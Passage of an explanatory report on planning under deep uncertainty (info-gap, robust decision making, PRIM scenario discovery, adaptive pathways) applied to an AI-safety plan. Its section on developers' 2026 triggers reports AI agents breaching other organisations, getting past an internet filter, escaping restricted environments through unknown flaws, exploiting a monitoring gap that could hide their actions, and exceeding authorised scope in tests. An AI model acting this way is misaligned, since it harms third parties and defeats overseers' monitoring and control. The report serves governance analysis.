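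Both claims can be true, because the same rule gives different advice when people apply it to different questions. The label matters for crediting the idea, but it matters more to a planner that maximin would require a worst case for AI, which nobody can credibly specify.

### When more robust means more likely to succeed

Ben-Haim's most ambitious claim is that choosing the more robust option can also maximize the chance of success, even if nobody knows the probabilities. He proves this for certain cases, including one where the result depends on a single uncertain quantity and either only rises or only falls as that quantity increases. Both options must also face the same uncertainty.

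With productivity fixed at 1, the example plan meets these conditions. At a minimum of S = 0.5, hedged is the more robust variant and is at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities are. When productivity can also vary, the more robust variant is no longer guaranteed to be at least as likely to succeed. At the same minimum, delay-first has the higher info-gap robustness, but hedged would succeed more often if every combination in the 61 and 56 percent comparison were equally likely. A real AI plan has many uncertain quantities, so its planners can't assume that the guarantee holds.

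Ben-Haim also cites evidence that foraging animals and investors behave as if they were maximizing robustness, in settings where competition would weed out those who chose badly. He co-authored the animal study and one of the investor studies. Even if the pattern is real, an animal finds food thousands of times and a species can adapt to the results, whereas a transition to very capable AI may happen only once.

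### Info-gap and RDM on the same climate problem

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) compares info-gap with robust decision making by using both to evaluate paths for greenhouse gas emissions when warming might trigger an abrupt change at an unknown threshold. In the paper's model, as in the lake problem, a decision maker can learn about the threshold over time.

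They used a version of DICE, an economic model of climate change, that McInerney, Lempert and Keller had also used in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (2012). In this version, the Atlantic Ocean circulation that carries warm water north can collapse, at a high economic cost, if carbon dioxide passes an uncertain level. A 2011 draft of the comparison, which Sniedovich reviewed, tested four strategies in 2,662 futures, each a combination of values for four uncertain quantities.

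Info-gap analysis and RDM led to similar but not identical policy recommendations. Hall and colleagues found that both represent uncertainty as sets of plausible futures and look for strategies that are not very sensitive to which one occurs, but that they differ in the order of their steps and in how they treat gains, losses and imprecise probabilities. Info-gap analysts assess good surprises in a separate calculation, called opportuneness, whereas RDM analysts often use regret, which counts a missed gain as a loss.

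If the work in the example plan must be finished, a sweep over the same ranges of p and r finds that delay-first succeeds in about 5 percent of futures and hedged in almost none. Delay-first is also ahead under info-gap, 0.117 to 0. At a minimum of 0.5, hedged does slightly better in the sweep and delay-first does slightly better under info-gap, so a planner who saw both results would probably conclude that the variants are about equally good at that minimum.

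In his 2011 review of the draft, Sniedovich asks why anyone would analyze the surroundings of one estimate when the whole problem has only 2,662 futures. With four strategies, that makes 10,648 results, which would fit in a spreadsheet. The objection is strong for that study, since a planner who already has a full list of futures can learn more by examining all of them. But someone has to choose the limits of the list, and in the example plan, raising the upper limit for r increased delay-first's share of successful futures about fivefold. Delay-first's info-gap robustness would stay at 0.117, because adding good possibilities does not change the worst case. RDM results depend on the ranges, while info-gap results depend on the estimate and on how the planner scales the errors.

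In the same review, Sniedovich objects to the draft's statement that neither method gives a strict ranking of decisions. He quotes advice from several info-gap publications to choose the most robust decision. The disagreement disappears once the minimum is specified. Info-gap gives a definite order for any one minimum, with ties where the curves meet, but the order can change from one minimum to another, as it does for the example plan at 0.375.

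### Uses so far, and a possible use for AI plans

Analysts have applied info-gap theory to subjects including rare species, timber harvests, port inspections and monetary policy. In Ben-Haim's 2008 overview, the application closest to AI is the design of neural networks that diagnose technical faults. *Info-Gap Theory* (Ben-Haim, 2025), a lecture that applies the innovation dilemma to public policy, uses an example from agriculture, and neither work covers AI governance.

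The method would suit an AI question that has one main uncertainty, a usable estimate and a clear minimum requirement. Plan A assumes that neither country hides more than about 1 percent of its AI computing power, and that a secret project with that much would need more than a decade to become dangerous. If the safety researchers need eight years, a planner could calculate how large the hidden share could be before a secret project would become dangerous in less time than that. The calculation needs a model of how fast secret projects progress, and any error in that model would also make the calculated robustness wrong.

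## Scenario discovery: finding the combinations of failures that sink a plan

An info-gap calculation gives how much error a plan can withstand, but it does not describe the futures in which the plan fails. A government told that delay-first finishes the work in 7 futures out of 25 still doesn't know which conditions to worry about. Scenario discovery searches the stored runs for simple conditions that most of the failures share, such as "the delay lasts two years or less". A scenario in this sense is a region of futures, which may contain hundreds of runs.

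Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, judges such a region by three measures:

- Coverage is the number of failures inside the region divided by the number of failures in all the runs.
- Density is the number of failures inside the region divided by the number of runs inside it.
- Interpretability is how easily people can understand the region. It has no agreed formula, so analysts usually count the conditions and the regions, and fewer is better.

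Improving one measure usually makes another worse. A region that contains every run has 100 percent coverage, but its density is only the overall failure rate. Shrinking the region to a single failing run raises its density to 100 percent but leaves it with almost no coverage.

### How PRIM works

Most analysts search with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). The statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published it in 1999 to find parts of a dataset where some quantity is unusually high. RAND researchers adapted it to scenario discovery by giving each failing run the value 1 and every other run the value 0, so the average value inside a region is its density.

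1. Mark each run as a failure or not.
2. Draw a box around all the runs. A box is a lower and an upper limit on each uncertainty.
3. Peel off a slice. For each uncertainty, try removing the few percent of runs with the lowest values, and then the few percent with the highest. With ten uncertainties there are twenty possible slices. Remove the one that leaves the highest density.
4. Write down the coverage and density of the smaller box. Go back to step 3 until the box holds too few runs to mean much.
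5. Choose one box from the list. The computer doesn't do this, because the choice depends on how much coverage the parties would give up for more density.
6. Paste. Try moving each side of the chosen box outwards again, and keep the change if the density does not fall.
7. Set aside the runs in the box and start again with the rest, to look for another group of failures. Analysts call this covering.

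The method is called "patient" because each cut removes only a thin slice, typically 5 percent of the remaining runs. Getting down to a tenth of the runs takes about 45 cuts. Halving the box each time would take fewer than four, but a bad cut does less harm when each cut is small.

### Peeling the example plan

This example uses the delay-first variant, with five values each of p (delay) and r (research productivity). The range for r now goes up to 1.5 to include research that goes faster than planned. A run fails if S is below 1, meaning the safety work is unfinished.

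| | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| r = 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| r = 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| r = 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| r = 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.50 | 1.88 |

Eighteen of the 25 runs fail, so the density of the full box is 72 percent. Each slice here must be a whole row or column, which is much thicker than a slice in a real study.

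PRIM can remove any of four slices. Removing the column p = 0 or the row r = 0.5 takes away five failures and leaves 13 failures in 20 runs, or 65 percent. Removing the column p = 1 takes away two failures and three successes, which leaves 16 failures in 20 runs, or 80 percent. Removing the row r = 1.5 gives the same numbers. PRIM needs a rule for ties, and here the rule removes the column p = 1 first.

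| Box | Runs | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 25 | 18 | 72% | 100% |
| p at most 0.75 | 20 | 16 | 80% | 89% |
| p at most 0.5 | 15 | 14 | 93% | 78% |
| p at most 0.5 and r at most 1.25 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 67% |

The last cut also involves a tie on density. Removing the column p = 0.5 would leave ten failures in ten runs, and removing the row r = 1.5 leaves twelve in twelve. Removing the row is better because it keeps more failures.

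How PRIM breaks the first tie affects which boxes it lists. If it removes the row r = 1.5 first, the next box is p at most 0.75 and r at most 1.25, with 14 failures in 16 runs, and the search still ends at the same final box. But it never reaches the box "p at most 0.5", which has the same coverage, a higher density and only one condition. PRIM picks each step by its immediate result, so it can miss good boxes.

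Most people would probably choose "p at most 0.5" from the table. The box below it has a higher density of failures, but it adds a condition and drops two failures to exclude one success. Pasting changes nothing, because raising the limit on p to 0.75 would lower the density to 80 percent.

The covering step then removes the 15 runs in the box, leaving the ten runs with three or four years of delay, of which four are failures. Peeling off the rows r = 1.5, r = 1.25 and r = 1 in turn raises the density from 40 percent to 50, 67 and 100 percent. The new box, "p at least 0.75 and r at most 0.75", contains all four failures. Together the boxes contain every failure and one success.

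A minister could use these two sentences:

- "If the agreement lasts two years or less, the safety work will be unfinished unless research goes at least a third faster than planned."
- "Even if the agreement lasts three or four years, the work will be unfinished if research goes at three-quarters of the planned pace or slower."

The box includes the condition about three or four years only because covering had already removed the shorter delays. All ten runs with r at most 0.75 fail, so slow research is enough to sink the plan whatever happens to the agreement. A later box is worth testing against all the runs to see whether it can be simplified.

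The boxes also help to test a revised plan. If the work must be finished, the hedged variant fails in the same 18 futures as delay-first and in one more, where the delay is three years and research goes as planned, so the planner has to look for some other change to the plan. If half of the work would be enough, delay-first fails in eight futures and hedged in six. Hedged succeeds in three futures with no delay where delay-first fails, but it fails in one with a three-year delay and very slow research where delay-first succeeds.

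### Decision trees

The main alternative to PRIM is Classification and Regression Trees (CART), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. CART splits the runs in two with a cut on one uncertainty, then repeats this on each part. Each cut is the one that best separates failures from successes.

For the example plan, counting mistakes is enough to choose the cut. Suppose each side of a cut is labeled with its majority outcome. A cut between p = 0.5 and p = 0.75 mislabels five cases, one success among the short delays and four failures among the long ones, while every other cut mislabels at least six. A second cut on the long-delay side, between r = 0.75 and r = 1, removes all four mistakes there. With these two cuts, the tree finds the same two groups of failures as PRIM. It also gives the rule that the plan succeeds when the delay is three years or more and research is at least on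 plan.

If the tree keeps splitting until no mistakes remain, it needs two more cuts and ends up with three failure regions, one of which contains only two runs. This fragmentation is the usual complaint about CART in bigger problems. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) notes that CART often does better than PRIM on coverage and density but tends to need too many regions for people to make sense of. An analyst can prune the tree by merging its last branches, but does not get a long list of boxes to choose from, as with PRIM.

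### The renewable-energy study

Bryant and Lempert (2010), in *Thinking inside the box*, demonstrated scenario discovery on a proposal for renewable sources to supply 25 percent of US electricity and motor fuel by 2025. Lempert (2008), in *Managing Risks of Aggressive Policies to Promote Technology Transitions*, describes the underlying model. It balances supply and demand in the electricity and motor fuel markets, which compete for the same biomass, and calculates how much more people would spend on energy.

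The figures below come from EMA Workbench's repeat of the analysis, which used 882 runs over nine uncertainties. The 89 cases of interest are the runs in which the requirement was very costly. The chosen box had limits on four uncertainties, a coverage of 75 percent and a density of 77 percent. The limit on the cost of making fuel from plant fibre made very little difference, and removing it left the three conditions in this table.

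| Uncertainty | Range tested | Range in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of cheap biomass, million tons | 450 to 1,000 | below 756 |
| Price of further biomass, dollars per ton | 90 to 200 | above 150 |
| Price elasticity of fuel demand | −0.8 to −0.2 | between −0.42 and −0.2 |

An elasticity of −0.42 means that people buy about 4.2 percent less fuel when its price rises by 10 percent. In plain terms, the requirement becomes very expensive when cheap biomass is scarce, the remaining biomass is expensive, and drivers hardly cut back on fuel. The box contains 95 runs, 68 of them costly, so its density is 72 percent. Its coverage is 76 percent. Five of the nine uncertainties are not part of the box's definition, which is useful to know when people may be arguing about all nine.

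The analysts then looked for another box to explain the other 21 costly runs, scattered among 787 runs. In the best candidate, only 35 percent of the runs were costly, below the 80 percent minimum they had set, so they stopped, leaving about a quarter of the costly runs without a simple description.

CART gave a less tidy answer on the same data, dividing the runs into eight regions. The best region had 61 percent coverage and 64 percent density. Adding the next best raised coverage to 83 percent but lowered density to 57 percent. The tree didn't use the supply of cheap biomass.

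Lempert's earlier analysis covered more uncertainties with 2,582 runs. One region of interest in the electricity market depended on only three of those uncertainties, two about the cost of wind power and one about how demand responds to prices. It had a density of 70 percent and a coverage of 67 percent. The researchers used results like these to compare the proposal with four redesigned versions, including one with a safety valve and one that counted energy efficiency as renewable energy. They concluded that careful design might keep the benefits of such a policy while managing its risks.

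### Choices that change the box

PRIM needs a threshold between failure and success, and moving it can change the resulting warning. Suppose the planner of the example plan would accept three-quarters of the work. Thirteen runs now fail instead of 18. The box "p at most 0.5" has a density of only 73 percent, and peeling further gives "p at most 0.25", with nine failures in ten runs and a coverage of 69 percent. The minister would now be warned about agreements of one year or less, instead of two years or less.

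As with satisficing, the line is easiest to defend when it reflects a real requirement. Otherwise, analysts can repeat the search with several lines and report which conditions appear every time. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) lists other options, including grouping runs with similar results and using more than two categories. These avoid a single line, but analysts still have to decide which groups are bad.

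Density and coverage also depend on the tested ranges, like any other share of futures. The box "p at most 0.5" has these statistics for three different upper limits on r, with the same steps of 0.25:

| Highest r | Share of all runs that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 100% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 72% | 93% | 78% |
| 2 | 60% | 81% | 81% |

A density of 93 percent therefore does not mean the plan has a 93 percent chance of failing if the agreement is short. No algorithm can correct a badly chosen range, but each party can have the search repeated over the range it finds plausible. In this example, the parties would agree that a delay of two years or less is a serious problem, whichever of the three limits they defended.

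### Boxes that fit the noise

With few runs, PRIM can also find conditions that are accidents of the sample. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, give an example with five inputs, of which only two matter. A run counts as a case of interest when one input is above 0.6 and another is above 0.8, except for a few labels that they flipped on purpose. In a sample of 100 runs, only nine met both conditions. Those nine points left gaps near the edges of the three irrelevant inputs' ranges, and PRIM cut the gaps off, putting limits on inputs that have no effect.

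One of two common checks for this is resampling, in which analysts run the search again on random parts of the data and count how often each uncertainty reappears in the box. In ten resamples of the renewable-energy data, the three conditions in the table above appeared every time. The cost of fuel from plant fibre appeared in 90 percent of them, and two other uncertainties in 20 percent.

The other check tests whether a condition improves the box by more than luck would. Without the limit on the cost of plant-fibre fuel, 68 of the 95 runs in the box were costly. With it, 67 of 87 were. If the limit had no effect, each run would have a 68-in-95 chance of being costly, and 87 runs would include at least 67 costly ones about 16 percent of the time. That is too often to rule out luck, so the analysts dropped the limit, although it had passed the resampling check. They call the 16 percent a "quasi"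 p-value, because a true p-value would require them to choose the condition before they saw the data.

Other researchers have changed the search. In *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) ran PRIM many times on randomly chosen uncertainties and combined the results. In three published cases, they found that the combined version held up better on new data and overfitted less. Arzamasov and Böhm compared a version of this idea with ordinary PRIM and their own method. Their method trains a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees, on the runs. It then uses the forest to predict the results of 100,000 new futures and searches those with PRIM.

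The tests used 32 mathematical functions and a simulation of an electricity grid, with each test repeated 50 times. The table shows averages. Consistency is the overlap between two boxes found from different samples of the same model, as a share of the total space the two boxes cover. The count of irrelevant inputs comes from 19 of the test problems.

| Method | Runs | Density of the final box | Irrelevant inputs in the box | Consistency |
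|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM | 400 | 81% | 2.8 | 43% |
| PRIM on random inputs, combined | 400 | 81% | 0.4 | 42% |
| Random forest, then PRIM | 400 | 91% | 0.1 | 53% |
| PRIM | 1,600 | 91% | 2.2 | 47% |

The combined version set far fewer irrelevant limits, but mostly because the researchers capped the number of inputs it could use. Its density was no better than ordinary PRIM's. This result is weaker than Kwakkel and Cunningham's, though Arzamasov and Böhm had to guess some settings that the earlier paper didn't give.

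The random forest gave about the same density with 400 runs as ordinary PRIM with 1,600, which is the basis for the claim of 75 percent fewer runs. This would matter for a climate model that takes hours per run. A model like the example plan takes almost no time, so an analyst can run the model itself for 100,000 futures. The forest also learns only from the runs it gets, so it can't reveal an abrupt change in outcomes that falls between them.

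Another way to save runs is to put them where the box is least certain. Torres Lahoz and colleagues did this in a study of whether more greenery would reduce stress in Copenhagen, adding runs in and around the current box. We can do the same by hand for the example plan. The grid has no runs between two and three years of delay, so the box "p at most 0.5" leaves open what happens in between. In five more runs at two and a half years (p = 0.625), the plan fails three times, at r = 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With that delay, the plan still needs research to go faster than planned, so the warning about short agreements should extend beyond two years.

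### Failures that do not fit in a box

A box limits each uncertainty separately, but uncertainties often trade off against each other. In the example plan, success depends on r(1 + 4p) being at least 4, so faster research can make up for a shorter delay. The boundary between success and failure is a curve, and PRIM needed two boxes to approximate it.

An oblique rule combines several uncertainties in one condition. For the example plan, "p plus r is at most 1.75" contains all 18 failures and one success, which is as good as the two boxes together. The success is the run with three years of delay and research on plan. No straight line could exclude it and still include every failure, because it lies halfway between two of them (p = 0.5 with r = 1.25, and p = 1 with r = 0.75). The rule uses one condition instead of two boxes, but a minister would have trouble interpreting it because it adds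 a share of a delay to a rate of research.

PCA-PRIM, a method from 2013, rotates the whole dataset to line up with its main directions of variation and then runs PRIM. In his master's thesis, *Thinking Outside the Box*, ter Horst (2025) points out that this applies one rotation to all the data, although the trade-offs may run in different directions in different parts of it. He tested six algorithms that build decision trees in which each cut can have its own angle, then compared the best, HHCART(D), with the established methods.

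The 2026 article by ter Horst and colleagues reports the comparison on two shapes, each with 10,000 points and some noise at the edges. One was a rectangle turned 45 degrees, which should be hard to fit with upright boxes. The other was a barbell, two discs joined by a bar.

| Shape | Method | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
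| Rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

On the rectangle, HHCART(D) beat PRIM slightly on both measures. But it split a simple shape into two regions with slanted edges and failed to find the four lines that would have described the rectangle exactly. On the barbell, its single region needed four conditions, each combining both inputs. Ter Horst and colleagues judged that the small gains were not worth the extra complexity. They tested only two shapes in two dimensions and chose PRIM's boxes by hand, so the ranking could change on other problems. The thesis also applied the methods to a model of the European Union's energy transition, where the rules that looked slanted turned out, on inspection, to be simple one-factor rules.

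Another approach searches for boxes that do well on coverage, density and interpretability at once, instead of peeling one slice at a time. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) tested this approach on the renewable-energy runs, among other data. The approach did slightly better than an improved version of PRIM but needed much more computing.

Few of these improvements have spread. According to ter Horst and colleagues, the main exception is a different formula for choosing which slice to peel, which spread because the EMA Workbench uses it by default. They conclude that PRIM is still the best choice for scenario discovery. People have to understand a rule before they can argue about it, so for an AI plan, a slightly worse box with two conditions is probably more useful than a better one with seven.

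## Signposts, triggers and prepared changes of plan

In the example plan, scenario discovery showed the minister that delay-first will probably leave the safety work unfinished if the agreement lasts two years or less. The government could choose the hedged variant now, which would mean less progress in every future where the agreement lasts. Or it could start with delay-first, watch for signs that the agreement will end early, and have the extra research teams ready to hire. Planners call the second kind of plan adaptive. It needs a signpost, such as refusals to admit inspectors, and a trigger, the value of the signpost at which the prepared change begins, such as two refusals.

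### Dynamic adaptive planning

*Dynamic Adaptive Planning* (Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel, 2019) extends Dewar's procedure. Planners define success, choose an initial plan, and look for what could make it fail, for example by scenario discovery. They deal with nearly certain dangers immediately. For the others, they choose signposts and triggers and prepare each response in advance, including the engineering designs and the budget.

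They illustrate this with a simplified plan for Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport. Strong south-westerly winds cut its hourly capacity almost in half, and climate change could make them more common. Under the plan, the airport designs a sixth runway but builds it only if the winds get worse, so otherwise it pays only for the design.

A prepared response can be one of four kinds, shown here for the example plan:

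- Defensive actions protect the plan without changing it. If critics claim that a country is cheating, the government publishes the inspectors' findings.
- Corrective actions adjust the plan. The government moves money from later years to extra research teams now.
- Capitalizing actions take advantage of good luck. If research goes faster than planned, the government offers to end the delay early in return for stricter inspections.
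- Reassessment means reconsidering the whole plan, though what the planners learned the first time makes the work faster. The government would need this if dangerous AI were about to arrive in three months instead of a year.

### Policy pathways

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined this approach with a way of sequencing possible actions, and used it to write a water plan for the Rhine Delta. Planners first ask how much change a policy can take before it stops meeting its aims, which is called the adaptation tipping point, and then ask when that point will arrive. A dike that protects a town against one metre of sea-level rise stops being enough at one metre, whether that happens in 2070 or 2130, so people who disagree about the speed of the rise can still agree on the tipping point.

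The next option also takes time to prepare. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) subtract this lead time from the date of the tipping point to find the decision node, the last moment when planners can start the next action and have it working in time. If the dike will be too low in 2080 and raising it takes 20 years, the decision node is 2060. Lead times also depend on earlier choices, since a new action may have to wait while builders remove an old one.

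Planners draw the options as a map like that of a metro. Each line is a policy that ends at its tipping point, and stations show where planners can change to another line. A teaching example uses an invented river, the Waas, where low water stops boats for 29 days in an average year and the planners will accept only seven. Switching to medium-sized ships fails within a few years. Small-scale dredging works until late in the century if the climate changes a lot. Large-scale dredging and small ships both work for the whole century. The planners choose small-scale dredging and keep the other options open, because large-scale dredging now would cost money decades before anyone needs it.

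### A pathway map for the example plan

Suppose the government needs at least half of the safety work done, and research goes as planned (r = 1). Delay-first achieves this if the delay lasts at least one year, so its tipping point is p = 0.25. Hedged achieves it even with no delay. The trigger should come before the tipping point, and p = 0.5 is a natural value because the same amount of work is then done under either variant. The government therefore switches to hedged when it expects less than two years of delay.

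The formulas for the two variants assume the government chooses at the start. For a later switch, suppose the plan gets a share of the hedged variant's gains and losses equal to the share of the first year left when the extra teams start work. If they start after six months, that share is half. With no delay, S is then 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, halfway between the two variants. With three years of delay, it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.94. A later switch makes less difference, but the break-even point stays at p = 0.5.

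With four years of delay at the left of the map and none at the right, there are three lines:

- Delay-first runs from four years to one year and ends there.
- Hedged, chosen at the start, runs all the way to no delay.
- Delay-first with a change to hedged after six months runs to eight months of delay.

The government can change from delay-first to hedged but not back, because it will have spent the money on the extra teams.

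The map depends on the aim. If only finished work counts, the delay-first plan needs three years of delay and the hedged plan needs all four, so switching lines never helps. The government would have to add another line, such as regulating its own companies to gain time.

### When a trigger works

The trigger above is flawed because nobody can observe an expected delay. Suppose the agreement will either provide three years of delay or collapse within the first year and provide none. Inspectors report after three months and again after six on whether any country has refused them entry. If the agreement is going to collapse, each report has an 80 percent chance of including a refusal. If it is going to last, the chance is 20 percent, because some refusals are just paperwork mix-ups.

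One official initially thinks a collapse is 20 percent likely and so expects 2.4 years of delay. After a refusal in the first report, the official raises that estimate to 50 percent, expects 1.5 years of delay, and wants to switch. A colleague who started at 10 percent now thinks a collapse is 31 percent likely, expects 2.1 years of delay, and does not want to switch. They have seen the same report but disagree about whether the trigger has fired. They can avoid this by agreeing beforehand that the trigger is a refusal, which both can see.

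They still have to decide whether one refusal is enough. Hiring takes three months, so teams hired after the first report start at month six, and teams hired after the second start at month nine. The table gives the average S for each rule, assuming the reports are otherwise independent.

| Rule | Agreement collapses | Three years of delay | Best if the chance of collapse is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep delay-first whatever happens | 0.25 | 1 | below 3% |
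| Switch only if both reports include a refusal | 0.29 | 0.999 | 3–16% |
| Switch if the first report includes a refusal | 0.35 | 0.988 | 16–43% |
| Choose hedged at the start | 0.5 | 0.875 | above 43% |

Waiting for the second report reduces false alarms from 20 in 100 to 4 in 100. But the government catches 64 collapses in 100 instead of 80, and the extra teams lose three months. One official would act on the first report, and the other, who started at 10 percent, would wait. Their disagreement matters very little, because the official who would wait loses only about 0.004 of S by agreeing to act on the first report.

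Being able to switch later also affects which plan the government should start with. Without any reports, it should start with the hedged plan if the chance of a collapse is above one third. If it can switch after the first report, delay-first is the better starting plan as long as that chance is below 43 percent.

The numbers would be very different with a longer lead time. If hiring took nine months, teams hired after the first report would start at month twelve, too late to do any of the early work. The refusal would be just as good a sign, but hiring in response to it would no longer help.

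A better signpost reduces both kinds of error. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend watching causes as well as results, because results usually change later and many other things affect them. For example, how often a storm barrier closes is a sign of rising seas, but alarms that it may have to close are more frequent and probably give an earlier signal. A river's average summer flow gives an earlier signal than its rare extremes. Flood damage is a late sign, but officials may find it more convincing.

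Someone also has to act on the sign. The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans for floods and fresh water, appointed a Signal Group of ten experts to watch for outside changes, and Haasnoot and colleagues developed their method there. Some of the people involved did not see the need, because the programme already used scenarios and updated its plans every six years. When the group warned early that the sea might rise faster than the plan assumed, the programme ordered more research instead of speeding up construction. This is a reasonable response to a weak sign if the research ends before the decision node.

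### AI developers' triggers in 2026

The leading AI companies have their own triggers, and in 2026 several fired. The table lists the main cases.

| Case | Trigger | Set in advance? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge | AI development gets ahead of adequate safeguards | Yes, but Anthropic changed the response in February | A pause now also depends on having a significant lead |
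| OpenAI's August pause | Its agents attacked another company in July | Apparently not | Two weeks without some kinds of training |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | A model may be able to carry out very dangerous cyberattacks | Yes | Tighter controls, then a restricted release |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model in training reached the internet | Apparently not | An 11-day pause |
| OpenAI's shelved release | A model went beyond what it was authorised to do in tests | Unclear | No public release in October as planned |

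The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

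There is a reasonable argument for the change. If one careful company stops while its rivals continue, dangerous AI may arrive almost as soon, and the careful company will have less influence over it. But if two companies are level and both follow the new rule, neither has a lead, so neither pauses, even if both lack safeguards. Under the old rule both would have paused. The new rule therefore removes the pause when the race is closest, which is probably when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. The added condition is also hard to observe, because a company has to guess how advanced its rivals' unreleased models are.

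OpenAI's Critical threshold is a clear case of a trigger that worked as designed. The company had already defined a Critical level of cyberattack ability in its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. By acting before it was sure, OpenAI accepted a higher risk of a false alarm, like the official who acts on the first refusal. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. Two days later it began to release the model, limiting the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The trigger led to the prepared response of restricting the model, but that does not show whether the restrictions were enough.

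The two training pauses came after incidents had already happened. From 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in training aimed at preparing models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

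*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Both reported causes are incidents, not measurements that OpenAI had said it would act on.

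Anthropic also paused after incidents. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Dropping the pledge therefore did not rule out pauses, but it made them harder for outsiders to predict.

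In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This warning came at a better time, before the public could use the model, and OpenAI acted on it. Outsiders can't tell from this report whether OpenAI had set a pass mark beforehand or judged the results when they came in, so they can't predict what it would do with a model that did slightly better.

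#### The October restart

A pause also needs a trigger for ending it. OpenAI had said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which leaves the judgment to the company that loses money while it waits. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of what it did before resuming. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they used previously unknown software flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and restarted on 1 October.

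That is a much better basis for restarting than the passage of two weeks, because OpenAI looked for the failure instead of waiting for the next one. It found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but routes that take more effort may still exist.

The reliability of the monitors is itself a signpost. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published the results of a pilot review that found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not verified the fixes.

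OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A government whose plan relied on the time gained from the pause would have kept relying on it for three weeks after the pause had ended.

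## Proposals and scenario exercises in AI governance

Before OpenAI's pauses in 2026, nobody outside the company could have known what would make it pause or for how long. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the whole field has this problem. AI companies' safety policies deal mainly with preventing harm, for example by testing models and restricting their release, and much less with what companies, governments and infrastructure operators would do together if prevention failed. Each of a company's triggers also tends to cover only one type of danger, so a model that copied itself out of its company's control but then failed to improve itself might not set off any of them.

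Mengesha recommends RDM as an alternative to planning around disputed forecasts, but does not run a model. Other researchers have argued for these methods or applied parts of them to AI.

### A registry of prepared responses

Mengesha's own proposal is a Scenario Response Registry, which would make each organisation's triggers and planned responses visible to the others before a crisis.

1. An independent panel writes a library of scenarios and specifies the harm in each.
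2. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file an if-then plan for each scenario. The plan states the threshold at which they would act, what they would do, and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes.
4. The panel updates the library after drills and real incidents.

For example, the authority could notice that two close rivals had both filed the pausing rule that Anthropic currently uses, under which neither would pause if they were equally advanced.

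Promises are easy to make, so Mengesha suggests giving companies incentives to plan well and follow through. Good plans could earn a company access to public computing power or government contracts. A company could also post a bond that it loses if it fails to act when its trigger is met.

Mengesha supports the idea with experiments in which groups must contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When the players don't know exactly where the danger begins, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it to succeed. The experiments support the registry only in part, because it would tell companies how others plan to respond but not how dangerous AI has to be before it causes a catastrophe.

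Mengesha also expects the registry to be useful if only some organisations join. Whether it is probably depends on the type of response. If members mostly warn each other about newly found security flaws, three companies out of four would get much of the benefit. If they plan to pause together, the fourth company could carry on and undo most of the benefit. An analyst would need a separate response curve for each case.

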